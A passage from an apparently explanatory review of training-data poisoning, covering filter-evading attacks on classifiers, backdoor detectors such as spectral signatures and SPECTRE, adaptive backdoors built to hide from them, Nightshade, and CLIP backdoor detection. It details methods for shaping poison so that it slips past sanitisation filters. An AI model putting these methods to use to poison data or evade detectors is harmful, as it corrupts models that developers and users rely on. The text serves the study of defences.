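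Clustering also helps the attack evade two of the other filters. A tight group of points can create one of the main directions that the SVD filter treats as normal. The training-loss filter fails because fitting 124 similar points reduces the model's total loss more than fitting one isolated point does, so the model fits them and their loss falls.

Koh and colleagues prove that an attack on two standard linear classifiers, the support vector machine and logistic regression, doesn't need varied poison to do the most harm. Their theorem assumes that the filter's feasible set is fixed and that, within each class, it is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted points is also accepted. An attacker who can produce a model with some number of poisoned points can then produce the same model with that number or fewer, placed at only two distinct locations, one in each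 class.

The reason is easiest to see for the support vector machine, whose loss on a point *x* with label *y* = ±1 is

$$\ell(\theta;x,y)=\max(0,\,1-y\,\theta\cdot x)$$

Training ends when the pushes of all the points on θ, together with a penalty on large weights, cancel out. A point that the model already fits comfortably doesn't push at all. Any other point with label +1 pushes θ by exactly *x*, so 60 poisoned points of this kind affect the model only through their sum:

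$$x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{60}=60\,\bar x$$

Sixty copies of the average point have the same sum, and convexity guarantees that the filter accepts the average. The same argument applies to the other class. With *k* classes, the attacker needs at most *k*(*k* − 1) locations, or 90 for the ten handwritten digits.

A defender could delete repeated points, but Koh and colleagues point out that the attacker can evade this by adding a little random noise to each copy. That would work less well for web pages, because pipelines such as Dolma 3 also remove documents that share most of their wording. The attacker would need pages that use different words but lie close together by the filter's measure.

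### Harm within the filter's limits

Clustering does little against the distance and slab filters, since 124 emails barely move averages taken over thousands. Here the attacker treats the filter as a set of limits and looks for the most harmful poison inside them:

$$\max_{D_p\subseteq F}\ L(\hat\theta;D_{\text{test}})\qquad\text{where}\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;D_c\cup D_p)$$

*L* is the average loss, *D*<sub>c</sub> the clean data, *D*<sub>p</sub> the poison and *F* the feasible set. The problem is hard because one optimisation is nested inside another. Each time the attacker moves a point, the defender's trained model changes, and the attacker needs the new model to measure the harm. Koh and colleagues first simplify the problem by computing *F* from the clean data alone and assuming that the filter removes no clean points. They then offer three attacks, each of which avoids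 the inner optimisation in a different way.

The *influence attack* approximates the effect of retraining. If a poisoned point *x̃* moves by a small step Δ, the trained model moves by about

$$-H^{-1}M\,\Delta$$

where *M* measures how fast the point's own gradient changes as the point moves, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The attack uses this estimate to move each point in the direction that raises the test loss, pulls it back to the nearest accepted position if it has left the feasible set, and repeats. The calculation with *H* is slow for large datasets, and the search can stop at a position that no small move improves, even when much better ones exist elsewhere.

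The *KKT attack*, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, starts from the model the attacker wants. Koh and colleagues obtain this *decoy* by training on the clean data plus mislabelled test examples. They then look for one point in each class that would make the decoy the result of the defender's training:

$$g_c+\varepsilon_+\nabla\ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}};x_+,+1)+\varepsilon_-\nabla\ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}};x_-,-1)\approx 0$$

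Here *g*<sub>c</sub> is the average gradient of the clean data at the decoy, including the penalty on large weights, and ε₊ and ε₋ are the amounts of poison in the two classes. The attacker can use this equation without retraining the model. The method is approximate because the attacker may be unable to reach the chosen decoy, or another model may be more harmful, so the attacker tries dozens of decoys. A decoy also helps against the training-loss filter, because the attacker knows roughly which model that filter will use and can choose points with a low loss under it.

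The *min–max attack* maximises the loss on the combined training data instead of the loss on test data. The defender minimises the same loss, so the nested problem becomes a single minimax problem. Steinhardt and colleagues' loop for computing certificates solves it by repeatedly adding the accepted point with the highest loss. Used alone, the loop tends to choose points so extreme that the model fails to fit them, and the training-loss filter then removes them. Koh and colleagues therefore admit only points with a low loss under a decoy model.

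Both text datasets describe a document by its word counts, which must be whole numbers. When an attack assigns a word a count of 0.3, Koh and colleagues round it up to 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise down to 0. The average count stays at 0.3, but the average squared count rises from 0.09 to 0.3. Added up over thousands of words, these increases can push a point past the distance limit, so they apply the limit to the expected squared distance after rounding. The counts don't have to match an email that a person could read. The attacker therefore has more freedom here than on the web, where the text also has to pass filters for repetition, perplexity or quality.

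### Damage to the text classifiers

Koh and colleagues tested each attack against the five filters separately and counted only the damage it did against the most effective filter. Their best attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews. The table gives the results on Enron, and its times are for attacks on the distance filter.

| Attack | Time to compute | Error, test emails known | Error, test emails unknown |
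|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 286 minutes to reach 17% error | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| KKT | 27 seconds to reach 17% error | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Min–max | 28 minutes to its first result, 23.0% error | 23.7% | 19.0% |

The same filters defeated earlier attacks that ignored them. An influence attack that respected the distance and slab limits but didn't cluster its points reached at most 11% error under the SVD and training-loss filters. The min–max attack without a decoy reached 10.0% error under the training-loss filter. An attack that could only flip the labels of real emails raised error by about 2 percentage points, even though it faced only the distance filter. A developer who tested the filters only against these attacks would have had good reason to trust them.

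The new attacks did much less damage on image data. With 3% poison, the influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7. These results agree with the low certified ceilings for both datasets. On all ten MNIST digits, the min–max attack raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% under the better of the two filters tested. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions and the separation between classes may also help explain the difference, but they leave the question open.

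The last column of the Enron table gives results for an attacker who doesn't know the test emails and uses the training emails instead. The min–max attack keeps most of its effect, while the influence attack, which fits the test set most closely, loses the most.

Koh and colleagues also gave the attacker wrong information about the defender's training. Under the distance filter, the poison generally did more damage when the defender penalised large weights more heavily, a common precaution meant to limit the effect of any single point. A heavily penalised model can't fit both the clean data and the poison well, so it loses accuracy on the clean data. When the defender stopped training after one pass through the data, or used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the training-loss filter now removed enough poison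 to reduce the damage substantially.

An attacker can evaluate the distance and slab filters from the data alone, but the training-loss filter depends on the defender's own model, and a wrong guess about that model exposed the poison. This is some evidence for keeping part of a pipeline private, though it comes from one dataset and the attackers had left no margin for error. Koh and colleagues recommend that attackers use a more cautious loss threshold, which might restore some of the attack's effectiveness.

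Koh and colleagues doubt that a model of genuine email more sophisticated than the five filters would expose the poison. As the example in ten thousand dimensions illustrates, points can each be typical of the clean data and still shift its average if they all deviate in the same direction. They have more hope for methods backed by proofs, including *Sever*, but suggest that researchers first test *Sever* with attacks designed to defeat it.

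### The trace a backdoor leaves in a network

Unlike the Enron attacks, which damage a classifier's overall accuracy, a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, so detectors have to use other evidence. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for that evidence in a network's *representations*, the lists of numbers into which its later layers convert each image. In a typical attack, the poison might be images of aeroplanes with an added coloured pixel and the label "bird". For the network to produce that label, the pixel has to override everything else in the picture. The signal for this pixel, the trigger, therefore becomes very strong, and it appears only in the poisoned images.

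The detector runs in these steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, collect the representations of its images and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which they vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected.
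6. Train a new network on the rest.

This is close to a single round of robust mean estimation, applied to representations. Tran and colleagues prove that it separates clean from poisoned images when the two group averages are far enough apart:

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction and ε is the poison's share of the class. If 5% of a class is poisoned, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. At 0.1%, the distance is about 77σ. The proof makes no attempt to find the smallest possible constant, so the method may also work at shorter distances, but the rarer the poison, the more it has to stand out.

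Tran and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have 5,000 training images each. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class. In the experiments they highlight, the trigger worked on 74–99.9% of test images before filtering. The detector removed all the poisoned images in more than half of the runs and left 57 of 250 in the worst run. After retraining, the trigger's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels failed because ordinary pictures differ from one another far more than a trigger changes them.

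Ordinary variation within a mixed class might hide the poison. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets" and found that the detector still left at most six poisoned images in any run. A category of web pages would be far more varied. Tran and colleagues also tested only triggers that the attacker had made no effort to hide from the detector.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried the method on poisoned images without visible triggers or obviously wrong labels. Each test used 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the detector was set to flag 135. It found none of the poisoned images in most tests and about half of them in one, even though the experimenters had specified which class to examine.

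SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, was meant to strengthen a faint signature. As *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) summarises it, the method uses robust estimates of how the data varies to amplify the poison's signature. An example shows why this helps. Let the clean images in a class have a variance of 400 along one direction, perhaps because of lighting, and a variance of 1 along a second direction. The poison makes up 3% of the class and lies 20 units away along the second direction, which raises the variance there to about

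$$1+0.03\times0.97\times20^2\approx 12.6$$

The direction of greatest variance is still the one for lighting, so spectral signatures would score the images by brightness and miss the poison. If the defender divides each direction by its clean spread, lighting falls to 1 while the poisoned direction stays at 12.6 and becomes the largest. The estimate of the spread has to be robust, because if it included the poison's contribution, both directions would end up at 1 and the signal would vanish.

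SPECTRE did very well against the standard attacks, but its results against newer ones were less consistent. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* tested it on an attack against methods that compress a large training set into a few artificial examples. SPECTRE separated the poison on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy never exceeded 50% on a third image set.

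### Backdoors designed to blend in

In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) removed the trace directly. Their attacker trains the network both to perform its task with the backdoor in place and to make the representations of clean and poisoned inputs indistinguishable. The attack evaded the detectors of the time. It is relevant to someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger, but a person who can only publish web pages cannot control what the developer's training optimises.

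In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed that poisoned data alone could largely hide the trace a backdoor leaves inside the network. They made two changes to the usual attack. First, they added the trigger to some extra images but kept the correct labels. The network then has to weigh the trigger against the rest of the image, so its internal representations of poisoned images look more like those of ordinary ones. This change alone weakens the backdoor, so they also used faint, varied versions of the trigger in the training data and saved the full trigger for attacking the finished model.

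The paper compares its two adaptive attacks with six earlier ones on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 mislabelled or otherwise active poisoned images, about 0.3% of the dataset. The table's middle columns give the share of those images that each detector removed. Activation clustering and SCAn also look for separate groups among the representations.

| Attack | Success, no filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
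|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (fixed patch) | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blend (faint overlay) | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Dynamic (trigger depends on the image) | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| ISSBA (trigger depends on the image) | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 1.0% |
| CL (correct labels) | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 1.6% |
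| TaCT (works on chosen classes only) | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in each of the six earlier attacks, while also removing about 0.2% of the clean images. It removed only 7% of the poisoned images in one adaptive attack and none in the other. With any of the four detectors, the adaptive blend attack still succeeded at least 62% of the time and the adaptive patch attack at least 93% of the time.

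Activation clustering and SCAn, the weaker detectors, removed none of the ordinary Blend poison, which dates from 2017 and was not designed to evade them. Some of the apparent evasion in such experiments may therefore occur because the detector was never sensitive to that kind of trigger. SPECTRE allows a clearer comparison because it did catch the ordinary versions of the attacks.

Removal rates are also a poor predictor of how well a backdoor works after filtering. Spectral signatures removed about 63% of the poisoned images in both the ISSBA and TaCT attacks. The ISSBA backdoor then worked only 1.1% of the time, while TaCT, with about 56 poisoned images left, still worked 96.4% of the time. An attack can remain effective after a filter removes most of the poison if the remaining images are enough to teach the model the trigger.

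When Qi and colleagues fitted a boundary with full knowledge of which images they had poisoned, they still found a difference between the poisoned and clean images, though a much smaller one. A better detector might find that difference without that knowledge. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could eliminate it.

### What evasion costs the attacker

A filter that forces an attacker to use weaker poison is useful even if the poison passes. Qi and colleagues measured this cost by changing the number of correctly labelled images that carry the trigger while keeping the 150 active ones:

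| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | Success before filtering | Poison SPECTRE removed | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Evasion does cost strength. An attacker who adds 200 of these images gives up about 15 percentage points of success on an unfiltered network, and with 450 the loss is more than 30. But against a defender who runs SPECTRE, the 200 images raise the success rate from 9% to 78%. (Success after filtering is slightly higher than before it in some rows. Each figure is an average of three training runs, so this is probably chance.)

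The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with around 1,000 active images, because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the correctly labelled examples. Using less poison was not enough by itself, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poison from an ordinary Blend attack that used only 50 images. The attacker therefore has to limit the amount of poison as well as shape the data, and can't easily make up for a weaker trigger by adding more poison.

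Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argue that poisoning is harder when the whole defence is considered. They define *robustness* as a backdoor's ability to survive repair after training, and *detectability* as the defender's ability to tell from the finished model that its training data was poisoned. A backdoor made with many poisoned images is hard to remove but easy to notice, while one made with few is hard to notice but can be removed by a routine repair with little loss of accuracy.

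Lukas and Kerschbaum repair a model by training it to differ as much as possible from its old representations while keeping its accuracy on a small set of trusted images. They report that their defences worked against every data-poisoning attack they tested, including both of Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks, and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. The defender needed about 500 trusted images for CIFAR-10 (1% of the training data) and about 32,000 for ImageNet (2.5%).

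This is good evidence that getting poisoned data past a filter doesn't guarantee a successful attack. It doesn't show that filters force attackers to use weak poison, because both measured properties belong to the trained model, not the data. The attacks also predate these defences, and the history of SPECTRE shows how much a detector's record can change once attackers know about it. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that attacks on large models and datasets were easier to detect but harder to repair.

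### From labelled images to web pages

Researchers carried out these experiments between 2018 and 2023 on linear classifiers and image networks. The detectors are still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts spectral signatures to models of program code. The experiments show that a filter can work well against every known attack and fail against one designed for it. This result readily applies to larger systems because a single clear example is enough to establish it. The error and removal rates are much harder to generalize.

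Spectral signatures and the slab filter both look for a conflict between a picture and its label, so the lack of class labels on web pages is a problem for both. A developer could group pages by topic and look for outliers within each group, but an article that misstates which sea the Danube flows into would probably not stand out, because it would resemble many other pages on the same topic. A backdoor in text might still produce a conflict between a trigger and the odd response that follows it, if the model's representations capture that conflict.

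The amounts of poison also differ in scale. In the Dolma 3 pipeline, 9.8 billion documents remained after near-duplicate removal, and 3% of that is about 290 million pages. Few attackers could publish so many, so we can infer little from the damage to the Enron classifier about what a few hundred pages would do. A small share of poison also makes the defender's task harder. With 500 poisoned pages among 10 billion, the separation condition that Tran and colleagues prove would require the two averages to be about 11,000σ apart, which makes the guarantee useless. Smaller groups would reduce the required distance, to about 110σ if all 500 pages fell into a group of one million, but the developer would have to divide the corpus in a way that happened to put the poison in one group.

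Cost is another obstacle. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE need a network already trained on the poisoned data, and the developer then has to train again on the data left after filtering. This takes a few hours at most for CIFAR-10, but it would roughly double the cost of training a large language model. A developer could compute the representations with a much smaller model instead, but the poisoned pages might not stand out if that model never learned the backdoor.

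## Perturbed images and image–text filters

Unlike most web text, an image often comes with a label that a filter can check it against. This label is the *alt text*, a short description in the web page's code for people who can't see the picture. Developers of image models train on these image–caption pairs and discard the pairs that don't match. This works well against an attacker who puts the wrong caption on a picture, but much less well when the caption is right and the harm comes from pixel changes too small to see.

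### Scoring an image against its caption

The usual tool for this is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining), which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector of several hundred numbers. In training, CLIP takes a batch of pairs and adjusts both encoders until each image's vector points more nearly in the direction of its own caption's vector than of the other captions in the batch. A developer can then score any new pair by the cosine of the angle between its two vectors:

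$$s(x,t)=\frac{f_I(x)\cdot f_T(t)}{\|f_I(x)\|\,\|f_T(t)\|},\qquad \text{keep }(x,t)\text{ if } s(x,t)\ge\tau$$

Here *x* is the image, *t* the caption, *f*<sub>I</sub> and *f*<sub>T</sub> the encoders, and τ the threshold. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Good pairs rarely score near 1, because CLIP is trained only to rank the right caption above the others.

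*LAION-400M* (2021), the paper on an early open dataset, gives a threshold of 0.3, which the dataset's creators chose by looking at examples. *LAION-5B* (2022), on a much larger successor, gives 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for other languages. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the filter cut about 50 billion pairs to 5.85 billion for the larger dataset. DataComp, a similar project, kept the best-scoring 30% of its pool instead of fixing a threshold in advance. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still lists the LAION datasets as the most common choice for training open copies of CLIP.

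LAION's filter has public weights and a fixed threshold, so an attacker can score image–text pairs privately before publishing them. The score also measures only how well the caption matches the image. A photograph of a wide river with the false caption "the Danube near its mouth on the Baltic Sea" would probably pass because it shows a river.

### Small changes that move an encoding

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose one feature of an encoder is a plain weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either +1 or −1, and that each number varies independently from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 50. The sum then has a standard deviation of

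$$50\times\sqrt{786{,}432}\approx 44{,}000$$

If an attacker raises every number with a positive weight by 1 and lowers every other number by 1, the sum rises by 786,432, or almost 18 standard deviations, though nobody could see the difference in the image. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the sum by about 0.02 standard deviations.

The distance filter failed in ten thousand dimensions for the same reason. Many small shifts added up because they all pointed the same way. The figure of 18 is only illustrative, because neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other and real encoders are not weighted sums. But an attacker with a copy of the encoder can compute its gradient, which gives the most effective direction in which to change each pixel.

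### Nightshade

Artists who object to their work being used for training can apply this technique with Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes the program as a deterrent against companies that ignore requests not to scrape. The technique counts as poison here, regardless of motive, because it is meant to change how the trained model behaves.

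The target is a text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, and one concept that its users might ask for. To make the model draw cats when users ask for dogs, Nightshade starts with real dog pictures whose captions are strongly about dogs. It also has an existing model generate typical pictures of cats, called *anchors*. It then looks for a small change δ to each dog picture *x* that brings its encoding close to that of an anchor *x*<sub>a</sub>:

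$$\min_{\delta}\ \|F(x+\delta)-F(x_a)\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x)\le p$$

*F* is the image encoder of a text-to-image model. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look to people, and Shan and colleagues set its limit, *p*, to 0.07. In practice, they add a penalty for exceeding this limit to the quantity they minimise. A person sees a dog with a caption about a dog, but the model trains on encodings, and the encoding paired with the word "dog" now resembles a cat's.

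Shan and colleagues tested 121 objects and art styles on four models. They trained one from scratch on a million image–text pairs and updated three existing ones with 100,000 new pairs each. Pairing cat pictures with dog captions worked reliably only with 500 to 1,000 poisoned pairs. With Nightshade, 50 images produced wrong pictures 70–80% of the time, and 200 did more than 84% of the time. When the attacker's encoder came from a different model than the developer's, 200 images still succeeded in 72–90% of cases.

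These numbers are small partly because most concepts are rare. The word "dragon" occurs in 0.049% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used subset of 600 million pairs. An update of 100,000 pairs would contain about 49 dragon captions, so 200 poisoned images would outnumber the new clean ones by four to one. For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed grew in proportion to the clean data on the concept and averaged 2% of it. About 624,000 pairs in LAION-Aesthetic concern dragons or closely related ideas. If the 2% held at that scale, which nobody has tested, an attack on a full training run would need about 12,500 poisoned images.

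Shan and colleagues also tried filters that a developer might use, on 300 poisoned images per concept:

| Filter | Poison detected | Clean data flagged | Fall in attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image–caption match, on mislabelled pairs | 89% | 10% | – |
| Image–caption match, on Nightshade | 47% | 10% | Under 4% |
| Unusually high training loss | 47% | 10% | Under 5% |
| Outliers among training gradients | Under 32% | 10% | – |
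| New captions from a captioning model | Not a detector | – | Under 6% |

The first two rows show what Nightshade gains by using pictures that fit their captions. The match filter still removes almost half of its images, far more than the 10% of clean ones, so the perturbation does leave some trace in the score. But about 159 of the 300 remain, and that is enough. Replacing the captions fails for a similar reason, since the captioning model also describes the perturbed dog as a dog. (Captioning models have become a target too. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) mentions an attack that poisons the captioner in order to reach the image models trained on its output.)

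Monitoring how often each concept occurs did no better. More than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between two random samples of 500,000 clean pairs, and the poison changed the frequency of most targeted concepts by less than 30%.

Shan and colleagues chose correctly captioned pictures with match filters in mind, but they optimised the pixels against the text-to-image model's encoder rather than against CLIP. They suggest that the change has little effect on CLIP because the two encoders learn different tasks. Most of the evasion therefore comes from the captions matching the pictures, which is what the filter tests for. They add that a match filter customised to share the attacked model's features might do better, but leave that for later work. All the filters in the table are general-purpose, and none were trained on examples of Nightshade.

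### Backdoors as local outliers

Backdoors in CLIP's own training data look much easier to find. Carlini and Terzis showed in 2022 that poisoning 0.01% of the image–text pairs was enough to plant one. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) repeated that attack on the 2.3 million pairs they could still download from CC3M, a public dataset. They added a small black-and-white patch to about 230 images, or 0.01% of the total, and captioned them as bananas. The trained model then classified any picture with the patch as a banana.

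To find the poisoned images, they trained CLIP on the suspect data, took random batches of 2,048 images, and compared how isolated each image's encoding was with how isolated its neighbours were. One of their scores is the simplified local outlier factor:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here NN<sub>k</sub>(*q*) is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours of image *q*, and *d*<sub>k</sub> is the distance from a point to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. An image scores about 1 if its region is as crowded as those of its neighbours. It scores 3 if its sixteenth-nearest neighbour is 30 units away, while each of its neighbours is 10 units from its own sixteenth-nearest neighbour.

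Backdoored images cluster because they share a trigger, and clustering is how the poisoned Enron emails evaded a nearest-neighbour filter. Random batches separate these images when they are rare. If they make up 0.01% of the data, a batch of 2,048 contains one only about a fifth of the time and almost never contains two, so a backdoored image is almost always compared only with clean ones. At 10% poison, batches contain about 200, and the measure of how well SLOF ranks poisoned images above clean ones fell from 99.9% to 63% (50% would be guessing). Increasing *k* from 16 to 256 raised it to 99.99%.

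The table gives that ranking measure for several attacks, along with the share of clean images a developer would lose by setting the threshold to catch 95% of the poison. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are two image encoder designs.

| Attack | Ranking, ResNet-50 | Clean images lost | Ranking, ViT-B/16 | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false caption | 99.9% | 0.25% | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Faint overlay, false caption | 99.9% | 0.03% | 88.4% | 62.7% |
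| One chosen image, no trigger | 99.96% | 0.06% | 98.5% | 5.7% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 98.7% | 4.4% | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| Patch, correct caption | 97.1% | 11.2% | 71.5% | 79.1% |

With ResNet-50, catching 95% of the patch attack's images in CC3M would also remove about 5,750 clean ones, a trivial loss. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer can always detect the images with ResNet-50 and then train a different encoder on what remains. They also retrained models after removing the most anomalous 10% of the data. Nine attacks had succeeded 67–100% of the time before the removal. Afterwards, seven succeeded less than 1% of the time and the other two 9.6% and 15%, while accuracy on clean images changed by about one percentage point at most. The scoring took 15 minutes on four GPUs, but it needs a model already trained on the suspect data, and that training took about 100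 GPU hours.

The same detector ranked many placeholders for pictures that were no longer available, and a set of nearly identical birthday cakes, among the most anomalous images in the unpoisoned CC3M data. The cakes appeared 798 times, always with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". Huang and colleagues suspected that models had learned the cake as a trigger. They searched for an image pattern that would make a model choose this caption, and pasted the result onto ImageNet pictures. The pattern worked 92% of the time on their own model and 99% of the time on a public model others had trained on a related dataset.

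As a check, they ran the search for "great white shark", a caption with no such history, and got patterns that worked 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake and the shark searches from random values, but the gap is large. Nobody seems to have planted the cakes. The cake is a natural trigger, like Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball, and in this case an outlier filter found it.

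Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector. This attacker controlled the training process, which a web poisoner would not, and trained the model both to learn the backdoor and to give poisoned images low outlier scores. The detector then did slightly better than before. They conclude that full evasion is computationally infeasible, because an attacker would have to hide each image in every batch that might be drawn.

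One failed attack with one trigger is limited evidence for that conclusion. The attacker was powerful but didn't try the method that had worked for Qi and colleagues, who hid a backdoor by adding images with both the trigger and a correct label. The closest attack in Huang and colleagues' experiments is in the last row of the table, where the trigger appears only on pictures whose captions already mention bananas. Although it wasn't designed to evade detection, it was the hardest attack to detect with either encoder. On two other datasets, its ranking score was about 89% even with ResNet-50.

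Newer comparisons are less favourable to the detector. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares it with a plain CLIP-score filter and with a new filter of its own. The entries are percentage points by which each reduced the attack's success:

| Attack | CLIP-score filter | Local outlier detector | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 37.5 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Targeted (one chosen image) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| BadCLIP | 69.5 | 13.0 | 69.7 |
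| C² Attack | 2.0 | 6.1 | 92.9 |

The zero for the targeted attack conflicts with Huang and colleagues' near-perfect result on the same type of attack, so the detector's success must depend a good deal on the setup. The CLIP score works well when captions don't match their images but does almost nothing against the C² Attack. TraceGuard's own filter handled that attack but lowered the model's ordinary performance by 4.6 points.

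Attackers can also poison the captions instead of the images. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with generated captions and reached success rates of up to 96% for targeted poisoning and 99% for backdoors. Their poison got past three defences that change how CLIP trains. Huang and colleagues chose their detector to find triggers in images, and it scores only the image encodings, so it offers no obvious protection against poisoned captions.

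### Detecting and removing protective perturbations

Nightshade is one of several tools that alter pictures to keep models from using them. The best known, Glaze, comes from the same university and changes an artist's pictures so that someone who fine-tunes a model on a dozen or two of them can't reproduce the style. In the Reddit communities that Zhang and colleagues studied, such *image cloaking* was the main form of action against training data, while data poisoning made up 4.6% of all actions. Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times in total, according to the project page for LightShed, a tool designed to defeat both.

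Those downloads are also a weakness, because anyone can run the programs on ordinary pictures and make as many before-and-after pairs as they like. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to train a detector that identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and misclassified no clean ones.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how the detector works. LightShed trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version, to ignore what a picture shows and reproduce only the perturbation, δ̂. It then measures the entropy of this reconstruction, roughly the amount of varied detail in it. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the reconstruction:

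$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta$$

This works because the tools' perturbations are more regular than the pictures they alter, and lie in a small, structured part of all possible changes. The CLIP filter's 47% is far below LightShed's 99.98% because the CLIP filter looks for mismatched captions, while LightShed was trained on this exact kind of change. The gap is therefore little evidence of whether Nightshade images are unusual in general. The 99.98% figure applies to the tool as released. A new version with more irregular perturbations would be a different problem, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* explores that design idea.

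A developer may not need a detector. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried simple ways of cleaning pictures protected by Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The most effective was *noisy upscaling*, which adds random noise to a picture and then enlarges it with a standard upscaling program. The program has learned to remove noise, and it also removes most of the protection.

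They fine-tuned a model on 18 pictures by each of ten artists and had it draw ten subjects in each style. Five people per subject compared each image with one from a model trained on unprotected pictures. If the two were equally good, people would prefer the image made from cleaned pictures half the time. With noisy upscaling, the median preference rate was above 40% for all three tools. The method worked about as well for living artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), though protection varied a lot from artist to artist. Glaze partly failed even without an attempt to defeat it. When the model was trained with an ordinary fine-tuning script that differed slightly from the one Glaze's developers had used, people preferred 30% of the images made from protected pictures.

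Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, found that even this much preparation is unnecessary. They simply asked general image-editing models, without adjusting them, to remove noise from protected pictures. This worked in eight case studies on six kinds of protection and beat specialised tools, including LightShed on pictures protected with Mist. More capable models removed the protection better.

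Neither group tested Nightshade. Cleaning a training corpus would also take far more computation than cleaning a few dozen pictures. At one second of GPU time per picture, cleaning LAION-5B would take about 1.6 million GPU hours, roughly ten times the figure Shan and colleagues cite for training the first version of Stable Diffusion. A developer would more likely run a fast detector over everything and discard what it flags. Shan and colleagues would count that as a success, because it would keep the artists' pictures out of training, as the artists had asked.

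### Who moves last

Hönig and colleagues think these failures are inherent in protecting pictures this way, because an artist has to choose a perturbation when publishing, while someone who downloads the picture can wait, study the tool, and choose a method that defeats it. Glaze 2.0 came out after their user study and still failed against their methods. Glaze 2.1 was a response to those methods, but it could not help pictures already published with older versions, and nothing prevents a further attack on it.

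Optimising perturbations to survive a known cleaning step didn't help much either. Pleimling and colleagues built their own cleaning step into two protection schemes, and it still removed the perturbations. They suggest hiding the changes in the broad, slowly varying parts of a picture, where cleaning has less effect.

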